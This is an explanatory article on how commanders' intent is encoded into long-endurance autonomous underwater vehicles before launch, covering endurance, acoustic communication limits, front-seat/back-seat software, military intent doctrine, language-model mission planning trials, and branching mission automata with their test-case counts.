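# Encoding commander's intent into long-endurance autonomous underwater vehicles before launch

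## Underwater vehicles that work for weeks without new orders

An autonomous underwater vehicle (AUV) is a robot that travels underwater with no crew on board and no cable to the surface. Navies usually call it an uncrewed underwater vehicle (UUV). The University of Washington developed the first one in 1957, and researchers used it to study submarine wakes and how sound travels through the sea. Many AUVs still work for a few hours to a day or two at a time, with a ship nearby.

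Some newer underwater vehicles can stay out for weeks or months, and almost nobody can reach them while they are submerged. Whatever a commander wants such a vehicle to do or avoid doing must therefore be in its software when it leaves the pier. The central part of a military order is the commander's intent, a short statement of the operation's purpose and desired end state that guides subordinates when the plan no longer fits. A human crew can interpret that statement, but a vehicle needs it in another form. Engineers have tried several, including step-by-step scripts, fixed limits, abort conditions, priorities and goals.

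### Sizes, uses and endurance

Scientists send AUVs to map the seafloor, follow plankton blooms and explore the water beneath ice shelves, where no ship can go. Military uses are more numerous, and the 2004 update of the US Navy's *UUV Master Plan* ranked nine of them by priority, with reconnaissance first, mine countermeasures second and "time critical strike" last. Strike has since come closer to practical use. In September 2026, the Royal Navy launched a heavyweight torpedo from an uncrewed vehicle (Barrett, 2026, *Royal Navy successfully launches US Mk 48 torpedo from uncrewed submersible*).

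The US Navy sorts its underwater vehicles into small, medium, large and extra-large. Small ones go into the water by hand or from a boat, helicopter or submarine, and their missions last hours, according to Marine Technology Magazine (2021). An extra-large vehicle (XLUUV) normally leaves from a pier and makes its own way to the operating area, for missions of weeks or months. The Navy's engineering command defines the class as vehicles at least 54 inches (137 centimeters) in diameter, and *Navy Large Unmanned Surface and Undersea Vehicles* (Congressional Research Service, 2023) compares them to a subway car. *Uncrewed Maritime Systems* (Government Accountability Office, 2022) reports that the Navy first planned to use them to deliver payloads such as mines, so that crewed submarines would not have to take the risk. The Navy is now moving away from Orca, its first XLUUV, according to Defense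 Daily's *Spending Plan Outlines How Navy Seeks To Expand UUV Production*. In March 2026 it chose Anduril to develop another, with a stated range of more than 2,000 nautical miles, as Fletcher (2026) reported in *US Navy partners with Anduril to develop XL underwater vessel*.

Long endurance does not require great size. *Autosub Long Range 1500* (Phillips, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes the best documented of the long-range vehicles, a scientific one that Britain's National Oceanography Centre built for missions of up to six months and 6,000 kilometers with a light sensor load. It is 3.6 meters long and weighs 750 kilograms dry. The commercial HUGIN Endurance is about 11 meters long and weighs around 8,000 kilograms, but its maker, Kongsberg Discovery, gives its range as about 2,200 kilometers. The extra size provides room for heavier payloads and more power to run them.

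Much of the endurance comes from going slowly. Autosub cruises at 0.45 to 0.9 meters per second, less than walking pace. Phillips and colleagues divide the power a vehicle draws into the "hotel load" (sensors, computers, navigation and everything else unrelated to propulsion), the power needed to hold depth against the vehicle's tendency to float or sink, and propulsion, which grows with the cube of speed. Write *A* for the hotel load and the depth-holding power together, and treat them as fixed. Total power at speed *U* is then *A* + *kU*³, where *k* depends on the hull and propeller, and a store of energy *E* carries the vehicle a distance

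*R* = *EU* / (*A* + *kU*³).

The vehicle's range is greatest when propulsion takes a third of the total power. Doubling the speed from that point halves the transit time and cuts the range by 40 percent. A commander who wants the vehicle on station early therefore gives up range, and somebody has to decide how much before departure or give the software a rule for deciding.

### Why orders seldom arrive

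Seawater absorbs radio waves within a very short distance, and light does little better, especially in murky water. Sound travels much farther, but an acoustic link is slow, carries little data and varies with the depth and temperature of the water. Cosimo, Costa and colleagues (2026), in *Sea Trial Validation of the ROS-DESERT Middleware with Autonomous Underwater Vehicles*, tested three AUVs off the Italian coast in about 100 meters of water. They found that even at roughly one kilometer apart, the vehicles received more data packets after moving to a better depth. A vehicle on a long mission may be hundreds of kilometers from its operators. Phillips and colleagues state that no viable technology links a submerged vehicle to the shore without added infrastructure, such as an uncrewed boat that follows overhead and relays messages.

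The vehicle can use a satellite link when it surfaces. The link has low bandwidth, costs money and adds delay, so the vehicle compresses or thins its data before sending it, and the operators make decisions with incomplete information. A military vehicle has another reason to stay submerged, because an antenna above the water or a relay boat nearby can reveal its position. Physics limits contact, but the operators can have more of it if they accept more frequent surfacing, and they must decide in advance how often the vehicle will surface.

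### One mission from planning to recovery

In 2022 the National Oceanography Centre sent an Autosub from Plymouth to the edge of the continental shelf south of Ireland and back. The trip took five weeks and covered almost 2,000 kilometers with no support ship.

People make nearly all the decisions during planning, when they choose the work area, route, sensors and batteries. On this type of vehicle, the batteries can be rechargeable packs for short trials or up to 95 kilowatt-hours of single-use lithium cells for long range. These choices constrain each other because every sensor adds to the hotel load and reduces the vehicle's range. The planners also have to leave an energy reserve. The Autosub returned from its endurance trial with half of its installed energy unused.

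After launch, software steers the vehicle, and its hardest routine task in transit is working out where the vehicle is. Satellite positioning does not work under water, so the software usually relies on dead reckoning. Inertial sensors track the vehicle's motion, a Doppler velocity log measures its speed over the ground by bouncing sound off the seabed, and the software adds up the movement from the last known position. Phillips and colleagues put the error of this method near the seabed at under 1 percent of the distance traveled in a straight line. That is good for a short survey, but 1 percent of 2,000 kilometers is 20 kilometers, and the error keeps growing until the vehicle gets an outside fix or matches its depth measurements to a seabed map. In mid-water, out of range of the bottom, currents can carry the vehicle sideways without the sensors registering it. These errors limit how reliably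 the vehicle can follow an order to stay out of an area.

The division of work between people and software varies most while the vehicle is on station. The Autosub surfaced roughly every 24 hours to send sensor data and collect new piloting instructions, according to Marine Technology News' *AUV Boaty McBoatface Passes the Test, Returns to Plymouth* (Boaty McBoatface is the vehicle's public nickname). The trip lasted five weeks, but the software never had to manage alone for more than about a day. If the data showed something interesting or worrying, a pilot ashore could change the plan the next morning. Reports of record-breaking voyages tend to conflate how long a vehicle operates with how long it operates without new instructions.

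Some tasks cannot wait until the next morning. Phillips and colleagues cite an experiment in which a smaller long-range vehicle, of the Tethys type, tracked a moving boundary between fresher and saltier water for five days. Because the boundary kept shifting, no route planned beforehand would have stayed on it. The researchers instead programmed the vehicle with what to look for and how to follow it, and the software used the vehicle's measurements to find the boundary again and choose where to go.

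Kongsberg Discovery, which makes HUGIN Endurance, reports in *Smashing AUV records, HUGIN Endurance completes a multi-week fully autonomous mission* that the vehicle took a last position update from a transponder 10 hours into its dive and then ran for the rest of the mission without any human interaction. It returned with a position error of about 0.02 percent of the distance traveled, or about 440 meters over its 1,200-nautical-mile range. If the company's account is accurate, the mission is strong evidence about the vehicle's batteries and navigation. It is weaker evidence about the vehicle's judgment, because a vehicle can spend weeks alone on a fixed route and meet nothing that calls for a choice.

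People are still needed to recover the vehicle. Engineers lifted the Autosub out at a wharf in Plymouth, close to where it had started, but if a vehicle breaks down far offshore, somebody must find a ship and go out to retrieve it. Longer missions make this more likely because components have more time to fail, and marine growth on the hull, which hardly matters in a two-day survey, can slow a vehicle badly over several weeks. GAO noted that the US Navy's large uncrewed vehicles would also need people to operate them from shore or from another vessel, and that in 2022 the Navy had not yet worked out how many.

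### The front seat and the back seat

These vehicles usually run at least two software systems, often from different organizations. One steers, and another works out where to go. *An Overview of MOOS-IvP and a Users Guide to the IvP Helm* (Benjamin, Schmidt and colleagues, 2013), the manual for a widely known open-source autonomy package, calls this arrangement the backseat driver.

The front seat is the vehicle's main computer, which the manufacturer supplies along with its control software. The back seat is a separate payload computer that runs the mission. The front seat continuously sends the back seat navigation data, such as position, heading and speed, and the back seat continuously returns commands for heading, speed and depth. If the mission calls for a turn to the east at 80 meters, the back seat sends a heading of 090 and a depth of 80. The front seat, which alone controls the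 rudder and stern planes, adjusts them until its sensor readings match those figures. It does this without any information about why the vehicle is turning east.

Separating the mission software (the back seat) from the vehicle's controller (the front seat) lets a team write its software once and move it between vehicles, while each manufacturer keeps its controller private. *From market-ready ROVs to low-cost AUVs* (2021) describes a back seat that can run either on its own computer or as a program on the front seat's computer. *Morpheus* (2022) explains that the builders of a small, agile AUV ran both on one computer to save space.

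The front seat on Morpheus leases command of the vehicle to the autonomy software in the back seat for a period that the operators set beforehand. During the lease, the front seat still enforces a safety envelope, a set of limits that the back seat's commands cannot override. Another small vehicle lends control to a user's program in response to events. In an example from *SeaShark* (2020), the vehicle circles over a wide area with its camera running. When the program recognizes a lost fishing net or a pipeline in the images, it takes command and follows the object. After the vehicle has covered the object or reached a time limit, the mission ends or the vehicle goes back to circling.

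The division between front seat and back seat can limit what a commander can specify. *OtterROS* (2024), which concerns a surface vessel with the same arrangement, points out that the back seat often has no access to low-level telemetry or to the motors and rudders, and that the architecture does not define what information the front seat must share. A mission program may therefore be unable to detect that a motor is drawing too much current. If the commander wants the vehicle to turn for home when a motor starts to fail, the engineers must either put that rule in the front seat or make sure the back seat receives the necessary reading. In practice, the commander's wishes are split between the two, with the mission's purpose in the back seat and many of its limits in the front seat, so somebody has to check that they agree.

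### What has to be settled before launch

A vehicle might have orders to watch a strait for three weeks and return undetected. Its planners can set the route, dates and depth with some confidence. But during the mission, a fishing fleet might spread its nets across the approach, one of two sensors might fail on the fourth day, a current stronger than forecast might use up a third of the energy reserve, and an unidentified ship might stop directly overhead. The captain of a crewed submarine would weigh each of these events against the purpose of the patrol, and might decide that arriving late is acceptable but being discovered is not, or the reverse.

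With no captain on board and no way for the vehicle to call home, planners must weigh its choices before launch. They can specify a response to each event, give the software a rule for working one out, or set a safe default for events they did not foresee. Specific responses are the easiest to check before launch, but they cover only the events someone thought of. A general rule covers more, but it is harder to be sure what the vehicle will do under it three weeks later. How much of a commander's intent can be encoded in a form that people can check before launch, and what happens to the rest?

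## Commander's intent and the parts of it a machine can hold

Armies took up the idea of commander's intent because their orders, too, often arrived late or no longer fitted the situation. The US Army's *ADP 6-0* (2019), a doctrine manual on command and control, traces the practice to Helmuth von Moltke, who became chief of the Prussian general staff in 1857. Moltke believed that no plan was reliable after the first encounter with the enemy's main force, and wanted senior commanders to leave tactical details to the officers on the spot. The German army wrote the method into its field regulations in 1888, and it became known as *Auftragstaktik*, or mission tactics. A subordinate received a clear goal, the resources to reach it and a time limit, and then had to adapt to events, even if that meant violating earlier directives.

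The US Army's 1905 regulations advised officers to avoid detailed instructions if an order would take a long time to arrive and the situation might change in the meantime. Officers were to stress the objective and leave the means open. Engineers who prepare an underwater vehicle for weeks without contact face the same delay, but they usually write more detailed instructions because the vehicle has no officer aboard to work out the means.

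### Intent, order, plan and goal

The US Army defines intent as a statement of purpose and desired end state, a definition it takes from doctrine common to all the American services. The US Navy's *Commander's Intent* (2018), a guidance document for the submarine force, contains nearly the same definition. The end state is the set of conditions the commander wants to exist when the operation ends. Many statements of intent also list key tasks, which the force as a whole must perform. The full statement should fit in a brief paragraph that soldiers two levels down can remember.

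Intent differs from an order, a plan and a goal. Suppose a commander sends a vehicle to watch a strait. The order is to go there, stay three weeks and come back. The plan is the route, the depths and the timetable. The goal is a result the vehicle can reach or miss, such as recording every submarine that passes. The intent is the reason the commander wants the recordings, such as to give the fleet early warning. If the submarines start leaving by another channel, the vehicle can obey the order, follow the plan and achieve the goal without giving the fleet any warning.

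A captain who knew the purpose would move, or at least consider moving. Under US Marine Corps doctrine, quoted in the Marine Corps Association's *Commander's Intent*, commanders state their intent so that subordinates can depart from the original plan when something unforeseen happens and still serve their superiors' aims.

In the US Army, departing from orders can be a duty. Subordinates should report a changed situation and recommend a response if they have time. If they cannot reach the commander, or an opportunity is about to pass, they must depart from orders that no longer fit. They have to weigh the benefit against the risk of disrupting coordination with the rest of the operation, and ask whether the action furthers the higher commander's intent. A submerged vehicle is out of contact for most of its mission, the situation in which a human subordinate would have the most freedom to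 act.

### What people add to the statement

In April 1864, during the American Civil War, Ulysses S. Grant wrote to William T. Sherman, directing him to break up Joseph E. Johnston's Confederate army and then push into enemy country, damaging its war resources. Grant left the method to Sherman but asked to see the plan as early as possible. Sherman replied six days later, repeating both tasks and promising to keep Johnston too busy to send troops against Grant or another Union general. Sherman had understood what the common plan required of each army, and Grant could check the reply for misunderstandings before anyone marched.

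*Defining “Soldier Intent” in a Human–Robot Natural Language Interaction Context* (Holder, 2017) reviewed research on communicating intent for the US Army Research Laboratory, to find out what a robot would need in order to act on it. The report mainly concludes that even people need more than a statement of intent. They also need the rest of the order, which covers the situation, tasks, supplies and communications, and they rely on doctrine and rules of engagement. They also draw on what researchers call implicit intent, the expectations, values and habits that people acquire from years in the same service and culture. The less of this two people share, the more they have to write down. A vehicle lacks this shared background, so its planners would have to write down whatever part of it the mission depends on.

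Holder cites a 1993 analysis by Klein of 97 statements of commander's intent, which ranged from 21 to 484 words and often ignored the official guidance on content and structure. In *Put the Commander back in Commander's Intent*, Shafley describes a similar problem in the US Navy, where staffs fill the statements with standard terms that few readers can act on. As commander of a destroyer squadron, Shafley worked with the planners on their orders and still ended up explaining each one to the other commanders in plain language.

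Shafley's model of a good statement of intent is the letter Admiral Chester Nimitz sent to two subordinate admirals before the Battle of Midway in 1942. The five-sentence letter told them, in Shafley's paraphrase, to avoid attack unless they knew they could win. It could be short because both recipients were experienced enough to judge their chances. To give software the same instruction, somebody would have to specify how to estimate each side's strength and what probability of winning was high enough.

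Human judgment is also less dependable than the doctrine suggests. Holder describes a field experiment by Shattuck in which army battalion commanders wrote orders with intent statements, and their company commanders made plans from them. The company commanders then received two reports of changed circumstances. In one, something had blocked their assigned mission, but the larger objective was still within reach. In the other, they had finished early and had to decide what to do next. The battalion commanders accepted 17 of 32 responses as matching their intent, but six of those were poor matches, leaving 11, or about a third. Officers who had worked together longer did not do significantly better, and some pairs disagreed about what basic terms such as "delay" meant. An encoded mission that captures only part of a commander's intent should be compared with this record rather than with an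 ideal captain who always understands.

Armies catch many of these misunderstandings when subordinates ask questions at a briefing, explain their plans back to the commander in a "backbrief", and rehearse the operation. A vehicle's planners can do something similar in simulation, but only before launch, and the vehicle will not detect an odd instruction unless somebody has programmed a test for it.

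Holder ranks seven types of intent-based behavior in robots, from following a basic command to working with no consistent human input. A vehicle on a long patrol may need the last type. To choose its own tasks from a given end state, it would need a model of risks and rewards and a way to decide when to protect itself. Holder considers a robot to be acting on intent in the full sense only from the fourth type upward, where it starts turning a goal into tasks. "Go there undetected" is only the third type. Holder warns that the order may not match the difficulty in practice. It probably does not underwater, where a vehicle can follow a fixed patrol route without human input more easily than it can know whether anyone has detected it.

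Holder's review describes a study in which Winner and colleagues compared intent statements that prescribed specific courses of action with statements that gave priorities, such as how to weigh risk against cost. People who received priorities agreed more closely on what the commander meant and adapted better. This is encouraging for engineers because software can store priorities, though someone must first turn them into numbers or a ranking.

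### Three requirements for a mission definition

In 2017, researchers at the US Naval Postgraduate School asked when an operator could reasonably take responsibility for a robot's conduct. They started from how a commander expects a human unit to have trained for its task, to understand and acknowledge its orders, and to be able to tell how the task is going. They also noted that a robot does what its operators told it to do, which may not be what they meant. From these points they derived three requirements.

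1. **The operator fully understands the mission definition.** The definition must be rigorous enough for the operator to be sure that the vehicle will move from one task to the next as intended in all foreseeable circumstances.
2. **Nothing alters its meaning between approval and execution.** It is not enough for the operator to approve a readable version that someone later translates into vehicle commands.
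3. **It contains only behaviors that the vehicle can perform reliably.** A behavior is a software module that pursues one objective, such as reaching a waypoint. The vehicle must also recognize when it cannot complete a task and when it is about to break a constraint, meaning a condition that has to stay true while it works.

The researchers applied the approach to a search-and-sample mission with a handful of tasks. An intent statement is a harder test because its author wrote it for people. The following one is invented, but it has the parts that doctrine calls for:

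> The fleet needs early warning if submarines leave through the strait. Watch the deep channel for three weeks and report any departure promptly. Staying undetected matters more than unbroken coverage. At the end, the vehicle is home with its recordings and nobody knows it was there.

| Part of the statement | What planners could load | What is lost |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose: early warning | A high priority for reports | The reason to move if the submarines use another channel |
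| Key task: watch the channel for three weeks | A patrol area, depths, dates and a listening behavior | Knowledge of when a gap in coverage would matter most |
| Key task: report departures promptly | A confidence threshold for identifying a submarine, and a time limit for surfacing to transmit | Judgment about a doubtful contact |
| Priority: stay undetected | A minimum depth and a minimum distance from any ship the vehicle hears | Whether anyone has actually noticed the vehicle |
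| End state: home, with recordings and unseen | A recovery position, a return date and an energy reserve | Which part to give up if the vehicle cannot achieve all of it |

"Stay undetected" fails the third requirement because the vehicle has no instrument that registers whether a sonar operator has noticed it. The planners have to replace it with something the vehicle can measure, such as a minimum distance of three kilometers from any ship. The vehicle can estimate that distance and turn away before it breaks the limit. However, it may keep its distance from every ship and still be found, or abandon a good position because of a fishing boat that would never have detected it.

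The first requirement exposes a gap in the commander's statement, which ranks secrecy above coverage but does not rank it against the warning. Suppose the vehicle hears a submarine leaving while a trawler is two kilometers away. If it surfaces to transmit, the trawler's crew may see it, and if it waits, the warning may come too late. A captain might decide that this warning is the purpose of the patrol and accept the risk. The vehicle will follow whichever rule its engineers ranked higher, and they may not have considered this case. But writing the rules gives them a chance to find the conflict while the commander is still available to settle it.

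To meet the second requirement, the commander has to approve the rules and numbers as well as the paragraph. If the commander signs the four sentences and an engineer then chooses three kilometers, the engineer has decided how much risk of detection is acceptable. The vehicle's architecture can also change the meaning of what the commander approved. On some vehicles, such as Morpheus, the front seat enforces safety limits that the mission software cannot override. If such a front seat surfaced the vehicle whenever it detected a leak, a rule the commander might never have seen would put survival ahead of secrecy.

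The purpose is the hardest part of the intent to preserve. A mission can satisfy all three requirements and still leave the vehicle listening to an empty channel if the operator never thought of the other one, because the requirements concern only whether the vehicle will do what the operator approved. The planners could add a rule for that case, or give the vehicle a broader goal and software that works out where to listen, but the second option makes the vehicle's behavior harder for the operator to predict.

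### Language models as translators

Engineers have usually done this translation by hand. Large language models can now turn a plain-language description of a mission into a plan. They also have some of the background knowledge that Holder (2017) did not expect robots to be able to use soon. In *A Cognitive Architecture for Shared Autonomy in AUV Operations*, Ellis, Tran and colleagues (2026) tested three of these models on missions for a simulated underwater vehicle.

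Their system combines the models with an ontology, a structured store of facts about vehicles, missions and actions. One model reads the description and identifies the type of mission. Another compares the capabilities the mission requires with the vehicle's. A third receives a list of available actions, with the conditions that must hold before and after each one, and writes a plan the operator can revise. For a simple inspection, a good plan had four steps: start the mapping software, calculate a path that covers the structure, follow the path, and move to a position near the surface.

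The researchers gave each model two descriptions and ran each description five times. The simpler one asked for an inspection of a structure to produce a 3D map. GPT-OSS and Llama3 wrote plans that would have completed it in all five runs, and Qwen2.5 did so in four. The other description also mentioned identifying anodes, the metal blocks that protect a structure from corrosion, "which can then be tested". GPT-OSS produced a workable plan for this description in two of five runs, and the other two models never did.

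Five runs are too few to rank the models with much confidence. These were open models from 2024 and 2025 running on a single workstation with an 8-gigabyte graphics card, and more capable models would probably plan better. The drop between the two descriptions is still informative, because the second mission was only slightly longer and a competent technician would have found both routine.

The models also needed facts that a person on the job would have known. Ellis and colleagues asked them whether a vehicle without a manipulator arm could carry out the longer mission. Such a vehicle could do the inspection but not the anode test. GPT-OSS answered correctly every time when given the mission's requirements from the ontology, but in only two of five runs without them. Without the requirements, the models tended to declare the vehicle fully capable. The requirements did not always help, though.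 Llama3 correctly assessed a fully equipped vehicle in all five runs without them, but in only three with them.

Another error came from the wording. GPT-OSS sometimes classified the longer mission as an inspection only, and the researchers suspect that it read "can then be tested" to mean that someone might test the anodes later. That is a reasonable reading. A human technician who was unsure could have asked, much as Shattuck's officers could have asked what "delay" meant.

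In the final test, the models executed one of the GPT-OSS plans on a simulated vehicle with no faults. GPT-OSS called the four actions correctly without help. Qwen2.5 averaged 7.4 actions, 2.4 of them wrong, and needed a person to correct it 3.4 times per run. An operator could approve or edit each action as it came up, which would be impossible on a submerged vehicle far from shore.

Before launch, however, an operator has time to read and correct a plan. The system partly meets the Naval Postgraduate School's third requirement, because the planning model works from a list of actions that existing software can perform. The second is harder to meet, because the model comes between the operator's description and the commands. The operator would therefore have to approve the finished plan, and the vehicle would have to execute it without another model reinterpreting it.

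## Scripted mission plans and contingency branches

The simplest way to load a commander's wishes into a vehicle is a script, a list of behaviors in a fixed order. Each behavior has a condition that ends it, often a length of time. In a script for a short survey, the vehicle might dive to 30 meters, hold a heading of 090 for ten hours, run a set of parallel lines with its sonar on, and surface. The software runs each behavior until its ending condition is met, then starts the next one, and stops when the list ends.

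Scripts were the norm because most missions lasted only hours, a ship waited nearby, and a seabed survey follows lines that people can draw in advance. Scripts also run on modest hardware. Phoenix, a research vehicle that the US Naval Postgraduate School began building in 1990, first carried a control computer that could not run the school's more elaborate mission software. Engineers had to install a second computer before taking the vehicle to sea.

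Timed steps make a script fragile. If the vehicle in the example travels at 0.8 meters per second against a current of 0.2 meters per second, after ten hours it will have covered 21.6 kilometers over the ground instead of 28.8, and it will begin its survey 7.2 kilometers short of the area. Planners can end the step at a position instead of a time, but then a stronger current or a fishing net might keep the vehicle from arriving. If they add a time limit, they also have to decide what the vehicle does when the limit passes. A plain script can't include that decision because it always runs the next step as if the last one had worked.

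In *Recursive Goal Refinement and Iterative Task Abstraction for Top-Level Control*, McGhee, Brutzman and Davis (2012) criticize the simple scripts of scientific missions for lacking responses to failure. They think civilian missions should include these responses, as military orders usually do. Such a response is a contingency branch, a next step that planners write in advance for a foreseen outcome.

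### A submarine's chain of command in software

The Naval Postgraduate School's work on contingency branches grew out of a scheme for organizing a vehicle's software. *The Rational Behavior Model* (Byrnes, 1993) divides the software into three levels. *Run-Time Ethics Checking for Autonomous Unmanned Vehicles* (Brutzman, Davis and colleagues, 2013) matches each level to people on a crewed submarine.

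The execution level does the work of the crew members who move the rudders and diving planes. The tactical level corresponds to the officer of the deck and the other watch officers. It turns an order such as "search this area" into courses and depths and keeps track of the vehicle's surroundings. The strategic level takes the place of the commanding officer and chooses the next goal.

This software commander has no map and no sense of continuous time or position. It starts a goal, waits, and receives a short answer from the tactical level about how the goal ended. A human captain would discuss a doubtful contact with the officer of the deck, but the tactical level can only return an answer from a fixed list. McGhee and colleagues call this arrangement "totally authoritarian" and consider that an advantage, because the list is short enough for people to test every combination of answers.

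### The search-and-sample mission

Most of the group's papers use the same example. A vehicle searches Area A, takes an environmental sample there, searches Area B, meets a second vehicle in Area C and goes home. A plain script for this mission has five lines. With a branch for success and another for failure, it becomes the following.

| Goal | If it succeeds | If it fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Search Area A | Go to goal 2 | Go to goal 3 |
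| 2. Take a sample in Area A | Go to goal 3 | Go to goal 5 |
| 3. Search Area B | Go to goal 4 | Go to goal 4 |
| 4. Meet the second vehicle in Area C | Go to goal 5 | Go to goal 5 |
| 5. Return to base | Mission complete | Mission abort |

If the vehicle finds nothing in Area A, it skips the sample and moves on to Area B. If it finds something but cannot take a sample, it goes home. If any goal except the last fails, the vehicle has another goal to try.

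The table omits many details, including where Area A is and how to search it. Planners have to give these to the tactical level in a form the vehicle can use. When the group took up this problem, engineers generally wrote AUV missions in vehicle-specific languages, as Davis (2005) noted in *Automated Parsing and Conversion of Vehicle-Specific Data into Autonomous Vehicle Control Language*. The school's alternative was the Autonomous Vehicle Command Language (AVCL), which uses XML, a text format that both people and programs can read. According to the Naval Postgraduate School's *Autonomous Vehicle Command Language (AVCL) References*, AVCL covers mission scripts, plans and the data a vehicle records, and software can convert it to and from many vehicles' own languages.

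An AVCL goal describes a result and leaves the method to the tactical level. In one example, the goal is to search a rectangle of 500 by 3,000 meters for multiple targets with an expected detection probability of 0.8, and the vehicle's software works out the search pattern. *A Universal Multiphase Mission Execution Automaton (MEA) with Prolog Implementation* (McGhee, Brutzman and Davis, 2011) adds branches in XML by giving each goal two labels, one for the next goal after success and one for the next goal after failure.

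The wording of a goal determines what counts as success, and therefore which branch the vehicle takes. Under the AVCL definition, a thorough search of an empty area would presumably succeed, but the same search fails in a version of the mission where the vehicle is looking for a single object.

If a program converts an approved AVCL mission into a vehicle's own language, someone has to test the converter or review its output. Otherwise the converted mission may not meet the school's requirement that a mission's meaning stay the same after approval.

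### The Mission Execution Automaton

The researchers defined a Mission Execution Automaton to make the branching table precise enough for mathematical argument. They started from the Turing machine, a standard mathematical model of a computer with a finite set of states, rules for moving between them, and an endless tape for reading and writing symbols. They replaced the tape with an "external agent", which can be a robot, a person at a keyboard, or anything else that accepts commands and replies from a fixed vocabulary.

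The automaton is a list of eight items:

*M* = (*Q*, Γᵢ, Γᵣ, *b*, δ, γ, *q*₀, *F*).

- *Q* is the finite set of states. The search-and-sample mission has seven, one for each goal and one for each ending (complete and abort).
- Γᵢ is the set of commands that the automaton can send to the tactical level.
- Γᵣ is the finite set of responses that can come back, here "succeed" and "fail".
- *b* is a blank command. It starts nothing, so no response follows and the automaton stops.
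- γ: *Q* → Γᵢ gives the command for each state. For example, γ(1) is "Search Area A".
- δ: (*Q* \ *F*) × Γᵣ → *Q* gives the next state for each unfinished state and response. For example, δ(2, fail) = 5, because the vehicle goes home if it cannot take a sample.
- *q*₀ is the starting state, goal 1.
- *F* is the subset of *Q* in which the mission is over.

The function δ is the branching table in mathematical form. The next goal depends only on the current goal and the latest response, so the automaton has no record of what happened two goals earlier unless the planners create separate states for different histories.

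Because the external agent can be a person, an officer can rehearse the mission by playing the part of the vehicle. The program prints the command to search Area A and prompts the officer to type yes or no for whether the search succeeded. It then prints the next command. When the officer is satisfied, engineers replace the typed answers with reports from the vehicle's software, without changing the mission logic. In one version, the general controller takes 14 lines of Prolog, a programming language for logical rules, and the orders for this mission take 28.

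A Turing machine can run any computation, but this design gives up most of that power at the strategic level. It forbids loops, because a mission that can return to an earlier goal has an unlimited number of sequences to test. It also forbids goals that the vehicle can never reach or never leave. Any repetition must happen inside a tactical behavior, which fails if it reaches its time limit. This rule is awkward for long patrols. To have the vehicle listen every day for three weeks, planners must either put the repetition inside one large behavior or write 21 separate goals.

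### A third outcome

A commander cares about more than success or failure. For example, a vehicle might be able to finish a search only by passing too close to a ship. The researchers therefore attached six constraints to the mission, on matters such as navigation accuracy and distance from ships. Some apply throughout the mission and others only to particular goals.

At first, an impending constraint violation counted as failure. This kept the vehicle from breaking the constraint but could lead to a poor next step. For example, if the search equipment broke in Area A, the failure branch would send the vehicle to search Area B with the same broken equipment. "Constraint violation" was later added to the set of responses, giving every goal a third branch.

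In the simulated runs, an impending constraint violation during the first search sends the vehicle directly to the rendezvous. A violation at the rendezvous sends it home, and a violation on the way home aborts the mission. Skipping to the rendezvous makes sense when equipment is broken, because the vehicle can still meet its partner there. Only the two searches and the sampling require all mission systems to work.

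The same branch suits other violations less well. A vehicle that stopped searching Area A because of a nearby ship would also skip Area B, even if no ship was near Area B, because the response is the same whichever constraint is about to be broken. A constraint that covers the whole mission creates another problem. If safety equipment fails and stays broken, the rendezvous and the return home both violate the constraint as soon as they begin, and the vehicle runs through its remaining branches to an abort. One of the researchers' test runs follows this path, although they do not say what caused the violations. Planners who wanted a damaged vehicle to try to return home would have to exempt that final goal from the constraint.

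The automaton can accept more than these three responses. McGhee and colleagues suggest "not yet", and planners could add one for each constraint. Each added response makes the orders more precise and gives somebody more cases to check.

The group has tested only some of these ideas at sea. Phoenix ran its missions as plain sequences with no failure branches. Its successor, Aries, ran missions with success and failure branches in Monterey Bay. The researchers had not yet thought of the third outcome, so the evidence for it comes from simulation.

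### Counting the cases

A planner can count a mission's possible outcome sequences by working backward from the last goal. Goal 5 has two outcomes. Goal 4 also has two, and both lead to goal 5, so there are four sequences from goal 4 onward. Both outcomes of goal 3 lead to goal 4, which makes eight. At goal 2, success leads to the eight sequences that start with goal 3, and failure leads to the two that start with goal 5, which makes ten. At goal 1, success leads to those ten and failure leads to the eight that start with goal 3, so the mission has 18 possible sequences.

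McGhee and colleagues checked all 18 sequences by hand and found the results hard to interpret. They then noticed that the outcomes of goals 3 and 4 never affect what the vehicle does next, so they merged the two into a single step with no question at the end, which left six sequences. Even with such simplifications, they estimate that people can exhaustively test only about five or six goals before there are too many cases to check.

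The third outcome raises the total to 57 sequences for the five goals if a violation during the sampling or the second search sends the vehicle home.

A long patrol could easily need 30 goals, such as 21 days of listening plus several legs of transit and a few reports. If the vehicle attempts every goal in turn and each can succeed, fail or end with a violation, the mission has 3³⁰ possible sequences, or about 2 × 10¹⁴. Checking one every second would take a person more than six million years. But the mission has only 90 single transitions, three from each goal, and three runs would cover them all if every goal succeeded in the first, failed in the second and ended with a violation in the third.

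The figure of 3³⁰ is an upper limit. In an unbroken chain, the outcomes do not change the vehicle's next step, so planners could merge goals as the researchers did. Branches that skip goals also shorten the sequences. If each failure skipped one goal and each violation skipped two, the 30 goals would have about 128 million sequences, which a computer could list quickly but no officer could review.

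### What a check of every transition establishes

The next goal depends only on the current goal and the latest response, so the table of transitions determines everything the strategic level does. If tests show that all 90 transitions work as written, all 200 trillion sequences will also follow the orders as written.

McGhee and colleagues used this argument when they replaced the human tester with software that chose each outcome at random. They stopped after four runs, which happened to include all ten transitions of the two-branch mission. They considered it unnecessary to test the other sequences because people had already reviewed all 18 and agreed that the orders matched what they wanted. With 30 goals, nobody could do that review, so checking the transitions would show only that the software follows the table.

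The table itself may be wrong. When the researchers read through their six cases, they began to doubt a rule they had used since the previous year. They asked why the vehicle should go home after failing to get a sample in Area A when it could try again in Area B, and why, if the purpose was to get a sample, it did not go home after succeeding. They concluded that only a higher authority could answer. The rule had worked as written in every test, and checking single transitions would not have revealed the problem. They found it by reading a whole mission and asking what it was for.

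Reading a whole sequence also shows how the orders define success. Under the researchers' rules, the vehicle can fail both searches, miss its rendezvous and return to base, and the program will still report success. Each step is defensible, but few commanders would call the result a success. Model checkers, which search all the states of a model for one that breaks a stated rule, can find some such faults, but only if someone has written the rule.

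In these tests, a person or a random-number generator supplies the outcomes. At sea, the tactical level supplies them, so the branch the vehicle takes depends on how well its behaviors work. The researchers built a simulated minefield on a small grid and first had the vehicle search it by wandering at random. In one test, the vehicle failed to reach a target ten moves away within its limit of 100 moves. On the next attempt, with the same start and target, it succeeded. In a full mission, that difference would have decided whether the vehicle tried to take a sample.

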